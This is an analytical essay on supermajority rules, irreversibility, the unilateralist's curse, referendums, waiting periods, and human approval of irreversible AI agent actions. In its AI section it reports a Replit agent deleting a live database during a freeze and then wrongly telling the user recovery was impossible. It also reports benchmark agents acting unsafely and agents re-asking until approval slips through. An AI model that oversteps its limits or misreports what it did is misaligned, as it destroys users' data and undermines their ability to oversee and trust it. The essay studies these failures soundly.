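Suppose a project costs every voter 80 in each of two periods and pays 100 per period to those who benefit. Each voter knows whether she benefits now and has an even chance of benefiting in the next period. A voter who benefits now gains 20 at once but expects to lose 30 in the next period, so she would rather the project never happened. But in a large electorate under majority rule, a project rejected now has an even chance of passing in the next period, which would cost her 15 on average. Approving it now costs her only 10 on average, so she votes for it. Under a two-thirds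 rule, the project would almost certainly fail in the next period, so she would have no reason to approve it now.

Voters may also wrongly reject good projects, because those who don't benefit yet hope to pass them later. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold lies between about 64 per cent and two-thirds if projects of every cost are equally likely. A bare majority is the best rule when the first vote is final, but the worst when a rejected project can be voted on again. Even with the best fixed threshold, voters do worse on average than if the first vote were final.

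These results do not depend on irreversibility. When Messner and Polborn let voters repeal a project, with the same threshold for repeal as for approval, the case for a supermajority became stronger. A high threshold makes each decision last, so voters consider both periods instead of only their immediate benefit.

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, isolate the effect of irreversibility. In their model, a country votes repeatedly on leaving a union, and the share of people who would benefit from leaving changes from one period to the next. If the country could rejoin at will, a bare majority would be the best rule. If leaving is permanent, staying has an option value, and the best threshold rises. When the share who benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, their equations give a best threshold of

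(1 − √(1 − δ)) / δ,

where δ is the weight people give each period relative to the one before. It is 59 per cent if δ is 0.5, 76 per cent if δ is 0.9, and 91 per cent if δ is 0.99. The more people care about the future, the more agreement they should require.

A low threshold can also make the expectation of leaving self-fulfilling. If voters expect the country to leave soon whatever they do, those who would gain from leaving now have little reason to vote to stay, even if everyone would prefer that the country never leave. Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high.

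Campaigners know the value of another attempt. Moldovanu and Rosar quote Nigel Farage, then leader of the UK Independence Party, saying a month before the Brexit referendum that a 52–48 result for Remain would be "unfinished business by a long way". Leave won 52–48. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by about 60 to 40 in 1980 and by less than 51 to 49 in 1995, and a narrow Yes would have been much harder to revisit than either No.

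Several rules could make repeated votes safer. Moldovanu and Rosar consider making Remain permanent too if it wins by a large enough margin, which would end the repeated votes but give up the option to leave. Messner and Polborn find that groups do better with a low threshold for the first vote and a higher one for later votes. They doubt this is usually practical, because sponsors could present an old project as a new one.

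In their earlier working paper, *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, Moldovanu and Rosar examine a requirement that Leave win two votes in a row, which avoids hasty exits. A second vote might help because the group collects twice as many judgements. In the eleven-voter example, if an act needs six votes in each of two independent ballots, a bad act passes 6.1 per cent of the time and a good one 56.8 per cent, which is better on both counts than needing seven votes in a single ballot. If the same people vote in both ballots and learn nothing in between, the second ballot adds nothing.

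### When one actor is enough

Thresholds work only if no member of the group can act without the others. If any one of the eleven voters could carry out the act alone, a bad act would go ahead 99.6 per cent of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if everyone is unbiased and wants the common good, because whoever most overestimates the act's value decides.

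Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, but one person's decision was enough for rabbits to multiply and ruin large areas of farmland.

The chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead by mistake follows the same formula as the chance that a bad act passes in one of N votes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine actors who each estimate an act's value with a random error, typically about 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the act worthwhile. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent.

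"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes three remedies for cases where any one of several actors can carry out an act alone. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree, and sharing may itself be dangerous if the question is whether to publish something. Each actor can instead correct her own estimate by asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged against it. In a version of the model with four actors, each should act only if her estimate exceeds 1. This rule cuts the chance that an act worth −1 is carried out from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. Finally, an actor who remains convinced can defer anyway, for instance to a vote of the whole group.

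*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support such caution. Whistle-blowers and dissidents have often acted without general consent, and many were right. The objection is strongest for acts that others can undo, since society could reverse a reformer's mistake much more easily than it could remove Austin's rabbits. The remedies also assume that everyone wants the common good, so they would do little to restrain rivals racing to settle space.

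### The Endangered Species Committee

American law sets a voting threshold for allowing federal projects that threaten a species with extinction. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee, because its reservoir threatened the only known population of the snail darter, a small fish. Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a federal project from the Endangered Species Act. At least five of its seven members must vote for an exemption. Six are senior federal officials, and the seventh represents the affected state or states.

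The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* describes the other safeguards. A judge conducts a hearing, and the responsible secretary has up to 140 days to complete the hearing and write a report. The project must have no reasonable alternative, its benefits must clearly outweigh those of the other options, and it must matter regionally or nationally. The agency must also have avoided irreversible spending that would rule out the alternatives, so that it cannot settle the matter before the committee decides.

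By January 2017, agencies and others had sought only six exemptions from the Endangered Species Act, and the Endangered Species Committee had granted two. Agencies rarely need an exemption, because they can usually modify a project enough to protect the species. In 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, but Congress exempted it a few months later. In 1992 the committee allowed 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in the habitat of the northern spotted owl by five votes to two, the minimum needed for an exemption.

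The Endangered Species Committee's next exemption, in March 2026, covered all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The meeting lasted 15 minutes, according to WorkBoat's *Federal committee exempts Gulf drillers from Endangered Species Act*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had found the exemption necessary for national security, and the law requires the committee to grant one after such a finding. The committee concluded that the usual application requirements and standards therefore did not apply (Endangered Species Committee, 2026). All six members present voted in favour, saying they had no discretion, according to E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*.

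The order keeps the protective measures that agencies had agreed for the Gulf. Even so, PBS quotes a law professor who fears that, with this decision, officials could knowingly wipe out Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain. *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'* (Farah, 2026) reports that in June a judge dismissed a challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of the drilling because the exemption had made the challenge moot. The five-vote threshold did not protect the whale once a single official could make the vote a formality.

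### Referendums and constitutions

At the European Union's urging, Montenegro required a 55 per cent vote for independence in its 2006 referendum. The Yes side won 55.5 per cent, about 2,000 votes more than it needed, and Serbia soon recognised the new state. The hardest case for the rule, a result such as 54 per cent, did not arise. It would have kept Montenegro in a union that a clear majority had voted to leave.

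Thresholds based on the whole electorate can defeat even a large majority of those who vote. In 1939 almost 92 per cent of those who voted in a Danish referendum supported a new constitution. It failed because they made up only 44.5 per cent of the electorate and the law required 45. Scotland's voters narrowly supported a devolved assembly in 1979 but fell short of a similar 40 per cent threshold. In 1997, 74 per cent supported a Scottish parliament, so the threshold delayed the change by 18 years.

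Some constitutions require two successive parliaments to approve an amendment. Sweden has long allowed a bare majority to amend its constitution if a newly elected parliament passes the same text again. Denmark requires a second vote after an election and then a referendum. The election brings in new members and gives opponents time to organise, which makes the second vote more independent of the first.

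Hungary's constitution allowed a single parliament to replace it by a vote of two-thirds of its members. In 2010 the Fidesz party and its ally won two-thirds of the seats with about 53 per cent of the vote, and parliament adopted a new constitution the following April. Requiring a second parliament to approve it after an election might not have stopped them, since they won two-thirds again in 2014 with about 45 per cent of the vote, under an electoral law they had rewritten. An intervening election is a useful check only if the first majority cannot change the electoral rules.

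### Waiting periods for personal decisions

A delay of a few days can prevent irreversible mistakes by giving some people's anger or despair time to pass. The best evidence comes from laws that make handgun buyers wait before receiving their guns. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states over several decades and reported in 2017 that these laws reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent. They also found a smaller fall in gun suicides.

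Delay helps less when people have already thought the decision through and waiting can do harm. Since the late 1970s, Medicaid in the United States has normally paid for a woman's sterilisation only if she waits 30 days after giving consent. The government introduced the rule after doctors had sterilised poor women without proper consent. But in a 2010 Texas study, nearly half of the women who asked for postpartum sterilisation and did not receive it were pregnant again within a year. The waiting period was one of several obstacles they faced.

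A 30-day wait guards against passing moods, but it does little about regret that takes years to develop, because people cannot foresee what they will want after their lives have changed. An American study that followed women for up to 14 years after sterilisation found that about 20 per cent of those sterilised at 30 or younger came to regret it, compared with 6 per cent of those sterilised when older.

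A waiting period can make a decision worse if the options change while people wait. In 2015, Tennessee began requiring two visits at least 48 hours apart for an abortion. The share of abortions in the second trimester then rose by 62 per cent, according to Jason Lindo and Mayra Pineda-Torres.

### Whom a threshold protects

High thresholds favour the status quo, which may itself cause irreversible harm. If a species will die out unless a government acts, requiring nine of eleven votes to save it lets it die 88 per cent of the time, even when saving it is right. The threshold should instead apply to the irreversible option, whether or not that option is a change. Letting the species die should require nine votes, so three votes should be enough to save it. The Endangered Species Act similarly protects species unless five members of the committee vote otherwise.

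Requiring a supermajority for the less reversible option works only when one option is clearly more reversible than the other. Delaying the destruction of the smallpox stocks keeps a choice open but risks an escape, and a ban on digital minds could become as permanent as their creation. In such cases, deciding which side needs a supermajority settles much of the dispute in advance.

A high threshold also gives a minority a veto. Under a nine-of-eleven rule, any three voters can block an act or demand something in return for allowing it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The minority that gains a veto is not always the vulnerable one. For decades, southern senators used the US Senate's two-thirds requirement for ending debate to block bills against lynching, while many of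 the black Americans whom those bills would have protected could not vote. Buchanan and Tullock's other warning is about low thresholds. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they note that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of reaching agreement counted.

The people most affected by a permanent decision may not exist yet. Requiring unanimity protects only people who have a vote, so every living person could agree to something that ruins the lives of their descendants. Some governments have appointed officials to speak for future people. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to comment on bills, but it let the post lapse five years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies but cannot veto their decisions.

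Digital minds are harder to represent in a vote, because the vote may determine whether they ever exist and what they will want. A representative could argue against creating minds that would suffer, but it is unclear whether anyone could speak for happy minds that are never created. If digital minds can vote once they exist, their makers could decide later votes by choosing the minds' preferences or making more copies.

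## Human authorization before AI takes irreversible actions

An AI agent is a system that can act by running code, sending messages or operating other software. It can do something irreversible in seconds, long before any group could vote on it. The usual safeguard is an authorization rule, which requires a named person to approve such an action beforehand.

### Five steps

Suppose a museum asks an agent to free space on a server, and the agent finds 40,000 scans of old letters that look like duplicates. Under an authorization rule, five things have to happen:

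1. The agent recognises that deleting the scans would be irreversible. It may miss this if it wrongly assumes that a backup exists.
2. It stops. If only an instruction tells it to stop, it may fail to follow the instruction. A storage system that refuses to delete anything without an approval code is safer.
3. It presents the decision to the archivist. A prompt that shows only a line of code tells her nothing about the letters.
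4. The system records who approved what, and when. The record is much less useful if it leaves out what the archivist saw before she clicked.
5. The agent does only what she approved. It might find 2,000 more scans and treat her approval as covering them, or act on an approval she gave before a flood destroyed the paper originals.

If each step works 95 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole rule works only 77 per cent of the time.

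### What AI companies ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, covers most of these steps (OpenAI, 2025). The agent and the user agree on a scope, which sets the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts and the points at which the agent must pause for approval. The system records the scope and a time after which the agent must stop until somebody confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates to must keep to the same limits.

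Within its scope, the agent should prefer methods that are easy to reverse. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it should consider backing up the data and doing a dry run. OpenAI also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. A new section requires models to accept correction and shutdown and to support human oversight. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from the "root" level, which users cannot change, to one they can explicitly override. He regrets the change,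 though it may make little practical difference, since users could already agree to many side effects. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI concedes its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement. It asks Claude to take special care over destructive actions, because checking with a person is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask without halting all its work, or make choices that people can easily reverse. If it disagrees with its instructions, it should object or decline rather than take drastic action. Anthropic reserves absolute prohibitions for a few especially dangerous behaviours, since rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. An action does not fall under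 these prohibitions merely because it is irreversible.

### Laws and military policy

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For most uses, the article does not require anyone to approve each action. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

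The EU's AI Act addresses reversibility mainly in Article 7, which lists it among the factors the European Commission must weigh when adding new uses to the high-risk category. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

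The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, but the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The officials approve a type of weapon long before anyone knows the particular targets.

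Governments have been stricter about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and included no way to check compliance. It also did not rule out AI in the warning systems and planning that a leader would rely on, so a person could make the final decision based on a mistaken machine assessment.

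### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface for developers. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call and judged whether anyone could reverse it. It classed 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73 per cent is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

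Irreversible actions made up only 0.8 per cent of the sample, but they could account for a much larger share of the stakes. If each had 100 times the stakes of an ordinary action, they would make up about 45 per cent of the total. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample, and programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, so they can often undo changes. The irreversible share could rise as agents move into medicine or finance.

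Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

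Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, which it thinks would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That advice is sensible for actions people can undo. But watching is a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and irreversible, because a user who notices a deletion a minute later can no longer stop it.

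### Whether agents notice

An agent can ask for approval only if it recognises that it should. *WebGuard* (2025), by Boyuan Zheng and colleagues, tests this with 4,939 actions on 193 websites, which people labelled as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Low-risk actions have minor effects that people can reverse, and high-risk ones have serious consequences. Leading models caught fewer than 60 per cent of the high-risk actions. A small open model caught about 20 per cent at first and 76 per cent after training on the labelled examples, so it seems developers can train models to recognise such actions.

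*OpenAgentSafety*, from the same year, gave agents real tools such as file systems and web browsers. The agents behaved unsafely in 51 to 73 per cent of the tasks where they could go wrong, depending on the model. Both benchmarks tested models that developers have since replaced, and *OpenAgentSafety* covers many kinds of harm besides irreversible ones.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that nobody could restore the data, which could have led him to give up, but he tried anyway and got the records back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. This would make the agent less able to destroy live data even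 if it ignored an instruction.

### When approval becomes a habit

By August 2026, users of Claude Code were approving 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone does not show that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

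| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
| --- | --- |
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either of them | 943 (89.6%) |

The testers stopped only six commands that the automated check let through, so adding human review would have raised the total by less than one percentage point. Testers also became less careful as they went on, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

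These testers were not risking their own work, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since customers get more out of its agent when it runs without interruptions. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users choose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

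Many users also approve much more than the request in front of them. As of June 2026, 62 per cent had used a mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for commands. That click approves future actions that nobody has described yet.

Companies that make agents have responded by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic's automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. The agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, a competitor, reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that only about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that run continuously, in which users set rules for what the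 agents may do alone and a separate check runs before they act.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 8 are irreversible mistakes. A person who reviews them all and catches 13.6 per cent of the mistakes stops about one. If an automated check instead sends her only 89 per cent of the mistakes and 4 per cent of the other actions, she reviews about 47 requests, of which 7 are mistakes. She then stops more mistakes than before if she catches more than about 15 per cent of those 7, which should be easy if she has time to read each request properly.

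The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but notes that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A check with that miss rate is an improvement for deleting files, but it would be alarming for launching a probe.

### Approvers who cannot judge

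Even an attentive approver needs to understand the request. Users of Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to carry out single actions. People may have more preferences about plans, but a plan also includes its purpose, which a line of code often does not. The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

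An approver who learns about an action only from the agent that proposes it has little basis for refusing. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar, a separate source of evidence, showed nothing. The archivist would also have separate evidence if she could open the scans herself or ask a colleague whether the originals survive.

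As with repeated votes, a bad request is more likely to get through if the agent may keep asking. This could happen without any bad intent if the agent simply rewords its request after each refusal. The record should therefore include refusals, and whoever considers the next request should see them.

### Harmless steps and harmful delays

People who approve an AI's actions one at a time miss harm that builds up across them, as when a series of laws gradually weakens a democracy. An agent might send 300 polite emails that a person would approve individually but that together commit a company to a policy it never chose. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent also misses this kind of harm, because the researchers could not link individual tool calls into longer sequences.

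A partial remedy is to approve a plan with limits on its total effects, as the October 2025 Model Spec does with spending and time. The agent would need new approval when the total reached the limit, however small the next step. This works for money and the number of emails sent. Nobody has a similar running total for a society's dependence on AI systems, which would be the relevant measure for handing decisions over to them.

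Waiting for approval can itself cause irreversible harm. Some of the agents in Anthropic's data respond to fires, and an agent that must wake a manager before it shuts off a gas supply may act too late. Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review certain operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, because such attacks leave too little time. People can approve a class of urgent actions in advance and specify the conditions, but then they cannot judge each case individually.

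Designers can also reduce the number of actions that need approval by adding a delay during which an action can be cancelled. For example, deleting an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, so Amazon's cloud service waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, and the customer can cancel during that time. Nobody has to be alert when the request is made, but somebody must notice it before the period ends. An agent that scheduled a thousand keys for deletion could fill an inbox with warnings that nobody reads.

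A laboratory could schedule a training run with a waiting period and cancel it before it starts, but this protection ends when the run begins, which may also be when harm to a digital mind begins.

### Approving a choice about values

An approval covers one action by one system at one time. For a choice about values, requiring approval is useful partly because it makes somebody choose. A company might otherwise drift into letting a model design its successor's training. If the company had listed that step among the actions that need approval, the change would have a date and a responsible person. Somebody would have to list it early, while people still understood the work well enough to know what to include.

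An authorized person may also approve an action without considering the value question it raises. Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve a $40 million training run. The request describes the budget, the chips and the schedule, all of which she is entitled to approve. If the run would create a being that can suffer, nobody has considered whether to create it, and she has no authority to decide that. A better rule would require the agent to send the value question to a larger body, whose voting threshold would then matter. But the agent would first have to notice the question, which is harder than noticing that a file has no backup.

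In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's new Model Spec rejects the idea that an agent might avoid such difficulties by predicting what people would approve and acting on the prediction. The model may help users reflect on what they want, but it should not treat its forecast of their eventual decision as a decision they have made. The passage applies the same caution to what a future society should choose. This clearly conflicts with coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI acts on what people would decide if they knew more.

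Requiring actual approval keeps the decision with people, but it does not make them better informed. The archivist can read a few of the letters before she decides, but an official asked by an agent to approve the first self-replicating probe has no similar way to sample the results.

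## Whether a process-based target needs separate rules

Institutions use voting thresholds, waiting periods and approval requirements to treat some decisions differently from others. Whether an AI system with a process-based target should do the same depends on why people would trust it.

### The argument for separate rules

A rule is separate if the system follows it even when the process the system serves has reached a different verdict. For example, if a majority votes in a fair referendum to publish the weights of a powerful model, a system that only serves the process helps to publish them, while a system with a separate rule for irreversible steps declines until the vote meets some further condition.

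The argument has four steps:

1. People have reason to trust an ongoing process of reflection mainly because it corrects its mistakes, and not because each decision is likely to be right.
2. A one-way decision removes the chance of correction.
3. The reason for trust therefore doesn't extend to one-way decisions.
4. Where that reason is missing, the system should not carry out the verdict without some other safeguard.

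Suppose a society reflects equally well on its reversible and one-way value decisions, and gets 70 per cent of each right at first. If it later reverses nine in ten of the mistakes it can undo, it ends up with lasting mistakes in 3 per cent of its reversible decisions and 30 per cent of its one-way decisions.

The first step can be challenged because reflection also improves the first attempt. It brings in the people affected and exposes factual errors, and critics found the flaw in a version of Yudkowsky's proposal by argument alone. If more argument raised the society's initial success rate to 90 per cent, lasting mistakes would fall to 10 per cent of one-way decisions. That is still more than three times the rate for reversible ones, so trust in the process should be lower for one-way decisions, but not zero. One-way decisions therefore need more care, but the argument doesn't yet show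 that a rule has to provide it, because the process might.

### Trusting the process to be careful

People who reflect well can work out the value of waiting for themselves. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how they might do so without committing to a long delay. In its example, the country that leads in AI pauses development for one month, which it could probably do alone without losing its lead. By the end of the month its leaders know more and may extend the pause by another month, then by several. They base each decision on the latest information and the best AI advice.

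Rules written in advance lack that information. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They also warn that regulations are hard to change once adopted. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, and to hold off on strict rules for now.

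Relying on the process is circular. A society gets one chance to be cautious about a one-way decision, and it can't learn from failing. Defenders of the process could say that one which failed in this way was not a good one, but then nobody can tell beforehand whether they have a good one. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), the writer Wei Dai lists reasons for doubt: people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, they don't realise how bad they are, clever arguments and flattery easily lead them astray, and they might end their reflection early out of shared overconfidence.

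Repeated short pauses are fragile too. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of passing, a one-month pause has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a year. If each extension is twice as long as the one before, the chance is about 51 per cent. One commenter on MacAskill's post sees no clear reason why the extensions should lengthen. A ruler who seizes power for ten years has a constant motive to keep it for longer, but the motives of people who pause to reflect may change during the pause. Another commenter points out that advertising a short pause as the start of a long one could lose it supporters.

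Defenders of the process can still ask why people who can't be trusted to be cautious should be trusted to write good rules. The best answer is that people who write a rule before anyone can launch a probe don't yet know who would profit from the launch, and no rival is about to overtake them. But they also know less about probes. A separate rule is therefore more useful when the main danger is haste or self-interest than when it is ignorance.

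### A reserved list

The simplest separate rule is a list of actions that the system won't carry out on an ordinary verdict alone. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests starting with mechanisms that block the decisions most likely to lock in one outcome, such as launching von Neumann probes. A list is easy to check and hard to argue away, which matters if people are as easily misled as Dai thinks.

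If irreversible changes need separate rules, somebody has to decide which changes count as irreversible. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post about the economist's views, shows how widely the answers can differ. Hanson observes that many small choices often add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Counting those changes would bring ordinary social change under the rules. One commenter replies that a rule need only cover changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another answers that if any cost is acceptable, perhaps nothing is irreversible except total extinction, which would leave the rules almost nothing to cover.

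Particular cases are also hard to classify. A commenter on the same post imagines a government that funds research on Alzheimer's disease but forbids anything that would extend life beyond 120 years until humanity has decided whether it wants an ageless society. One discovery might both treat Alzheimer's and extend life past that limit. If the AI system classifies such cases, its own judgement determines which of its actions need permission. It may also have a stake in the answer if the question is whether to build its successor.

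A list could reasonably be short and incomplete, as long as it covers the few decisions with the largest stakes. Entries can also be written to take effect later. *How to make the future better* suggests rules on space that would apply only once AI progress has become explosive, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule more readily because it places no burden on them today. But a list can't include a kind of decision that nobody has thought of yet.

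### A sliding scale

Because irreversibility comes in degrees, a society could require more agreement and stronger evidence the harder a decision is to reverse, instead of drawing one line. Ord applies this idea to human extinction, the most extreme case, in *The Precipice*. Humanity should avoid killing itself off by accident, but it might conceivably learn that its extinction would be for the best. He therefore suggests delaying people's ability to choose extinction, or requiring a large supermajority, rather than banning it absolutely.

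People can get around a scale by splitting decisions. Under the formula used earlier, the best voting threshold is 1 − 1/√h, where h measures the expected harm from being outvoted. A project with h = 100 needs 90 per cent support, but if its sponsors divide it into 25 parts, each with h = 4, every part needs only 50 per cent. Opponents can raise the threshold for a harmless proposal by bundling it with an irreversible one. Sponsors can also lower a project's score by adding an undo mechanism that nobody would use, such as a shutdown command that a later government would not want to send.

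Rating a whole project before its first step and applying that rating to every part works when the project has a sponsor and a plan, but not for a gradual loss of influence to AI systems, which has neither.

The scale's evidence requirement amounts to a permanent ban on an act when only the act itself can provide the missing evidence, as may be the case with digital minds.

### Waiting for a long reflection

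The most demanding approach postpones all such decisions until humanity has worked out what it values. *For A Deep Reflection*, a defence of the idea, opens with Ord's description of people who have escaped the risk of extinction and can take their time choosing among possible futures. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints interviews from 2018 in which MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating such questions for 10,000 years. He says that, compared with billions of years of future, this is like a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

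MacAskill also considered having people tell AI systems, once the systems reliably obeyed them, to find out what is right and do it. He called this reckless because it would close off options, though he has some sympathy with the view that there are moral facts. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy and offer arguments while people kept the final judgement, at least for a very long time.

Robin Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) argues that preventing practically irreversible change for centuries would take a world government, and that people would grow used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, adds that any power strong enough to limit competition between societies could itself freeze their values.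 MacAskill concedes part of this in the book Hanson reviews, where he describes a "lock-in paradox": people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

Ord replied in a comment on Dai's post that Hanson attacks a straw man. He says that neither he nor MacAskill wants to stop all new technology, and that they would postpone only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. People could take even those steps during the reflection, once they had found the risk to be low. Hanson's reading has some basis, since MacAskill's book also favours preventing smaller lock-ins and suggests norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Ord's narrower version needs much less enforcement, but it also protects less, because the small choices that worry Hanson would keep adding up during the reflection.

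Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who works on reducing suffering, doubts that a long reflection is feasible or desirable. He thinks civilisation follows its immediate interests, and that believing anyone could steer it into such a period may be an illusion of control. Bad values or malevolent people could also come to dominate the process. He concludes that there is no substitute for reflecting now.

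The proposed length makes his doubt about feasibility more serious. For a 10,000-year reflection to have an even chance of lasting, the risk of breakdown would have to stay below about one in 14,000 a year. Half of national constitutions fail within nineteen years, which is a risk of roughly one in 28 a year. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a reflection could survive changes of constitution, as science has, but the gap is still very large. A one-century reflection would need a risk below about one in 140 a year.

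Another objection is that reflection in isolation may not work. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests that moral philosophy may need real situations to work on, which is close to Dewey's view. Ord's version partly answers this objection, because ordinary life, politics and experiment would continue, but people still wouldn't gain experience of the decisions they had postponed.

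Critics also dispute the order of events. According to *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference work, some argue that making the world safe already requires the decisions that the reflection was meant to settle. Dai similarly thinks humanity will be secure only after it has largely corrected its flaws, because until then it could derail the process. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first, and expects traps during the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. He also pictured the reflection taking place before superintelligence. Under the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, that would require halting the most advanced AI development within a few years at most.

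### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses the word for an intermediate stage in which society is already on course for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The essay compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. It rejects the pursuit of a finished utopia, but also finds Popper's method of solving one urgent problem after another insufficient, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a larger aim to decide which to tackle first.

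The essay's provisional list of a viatopia's features includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time. Two other features on the list conflict, because a viatopia should keep a wide variety of futures possible while having structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

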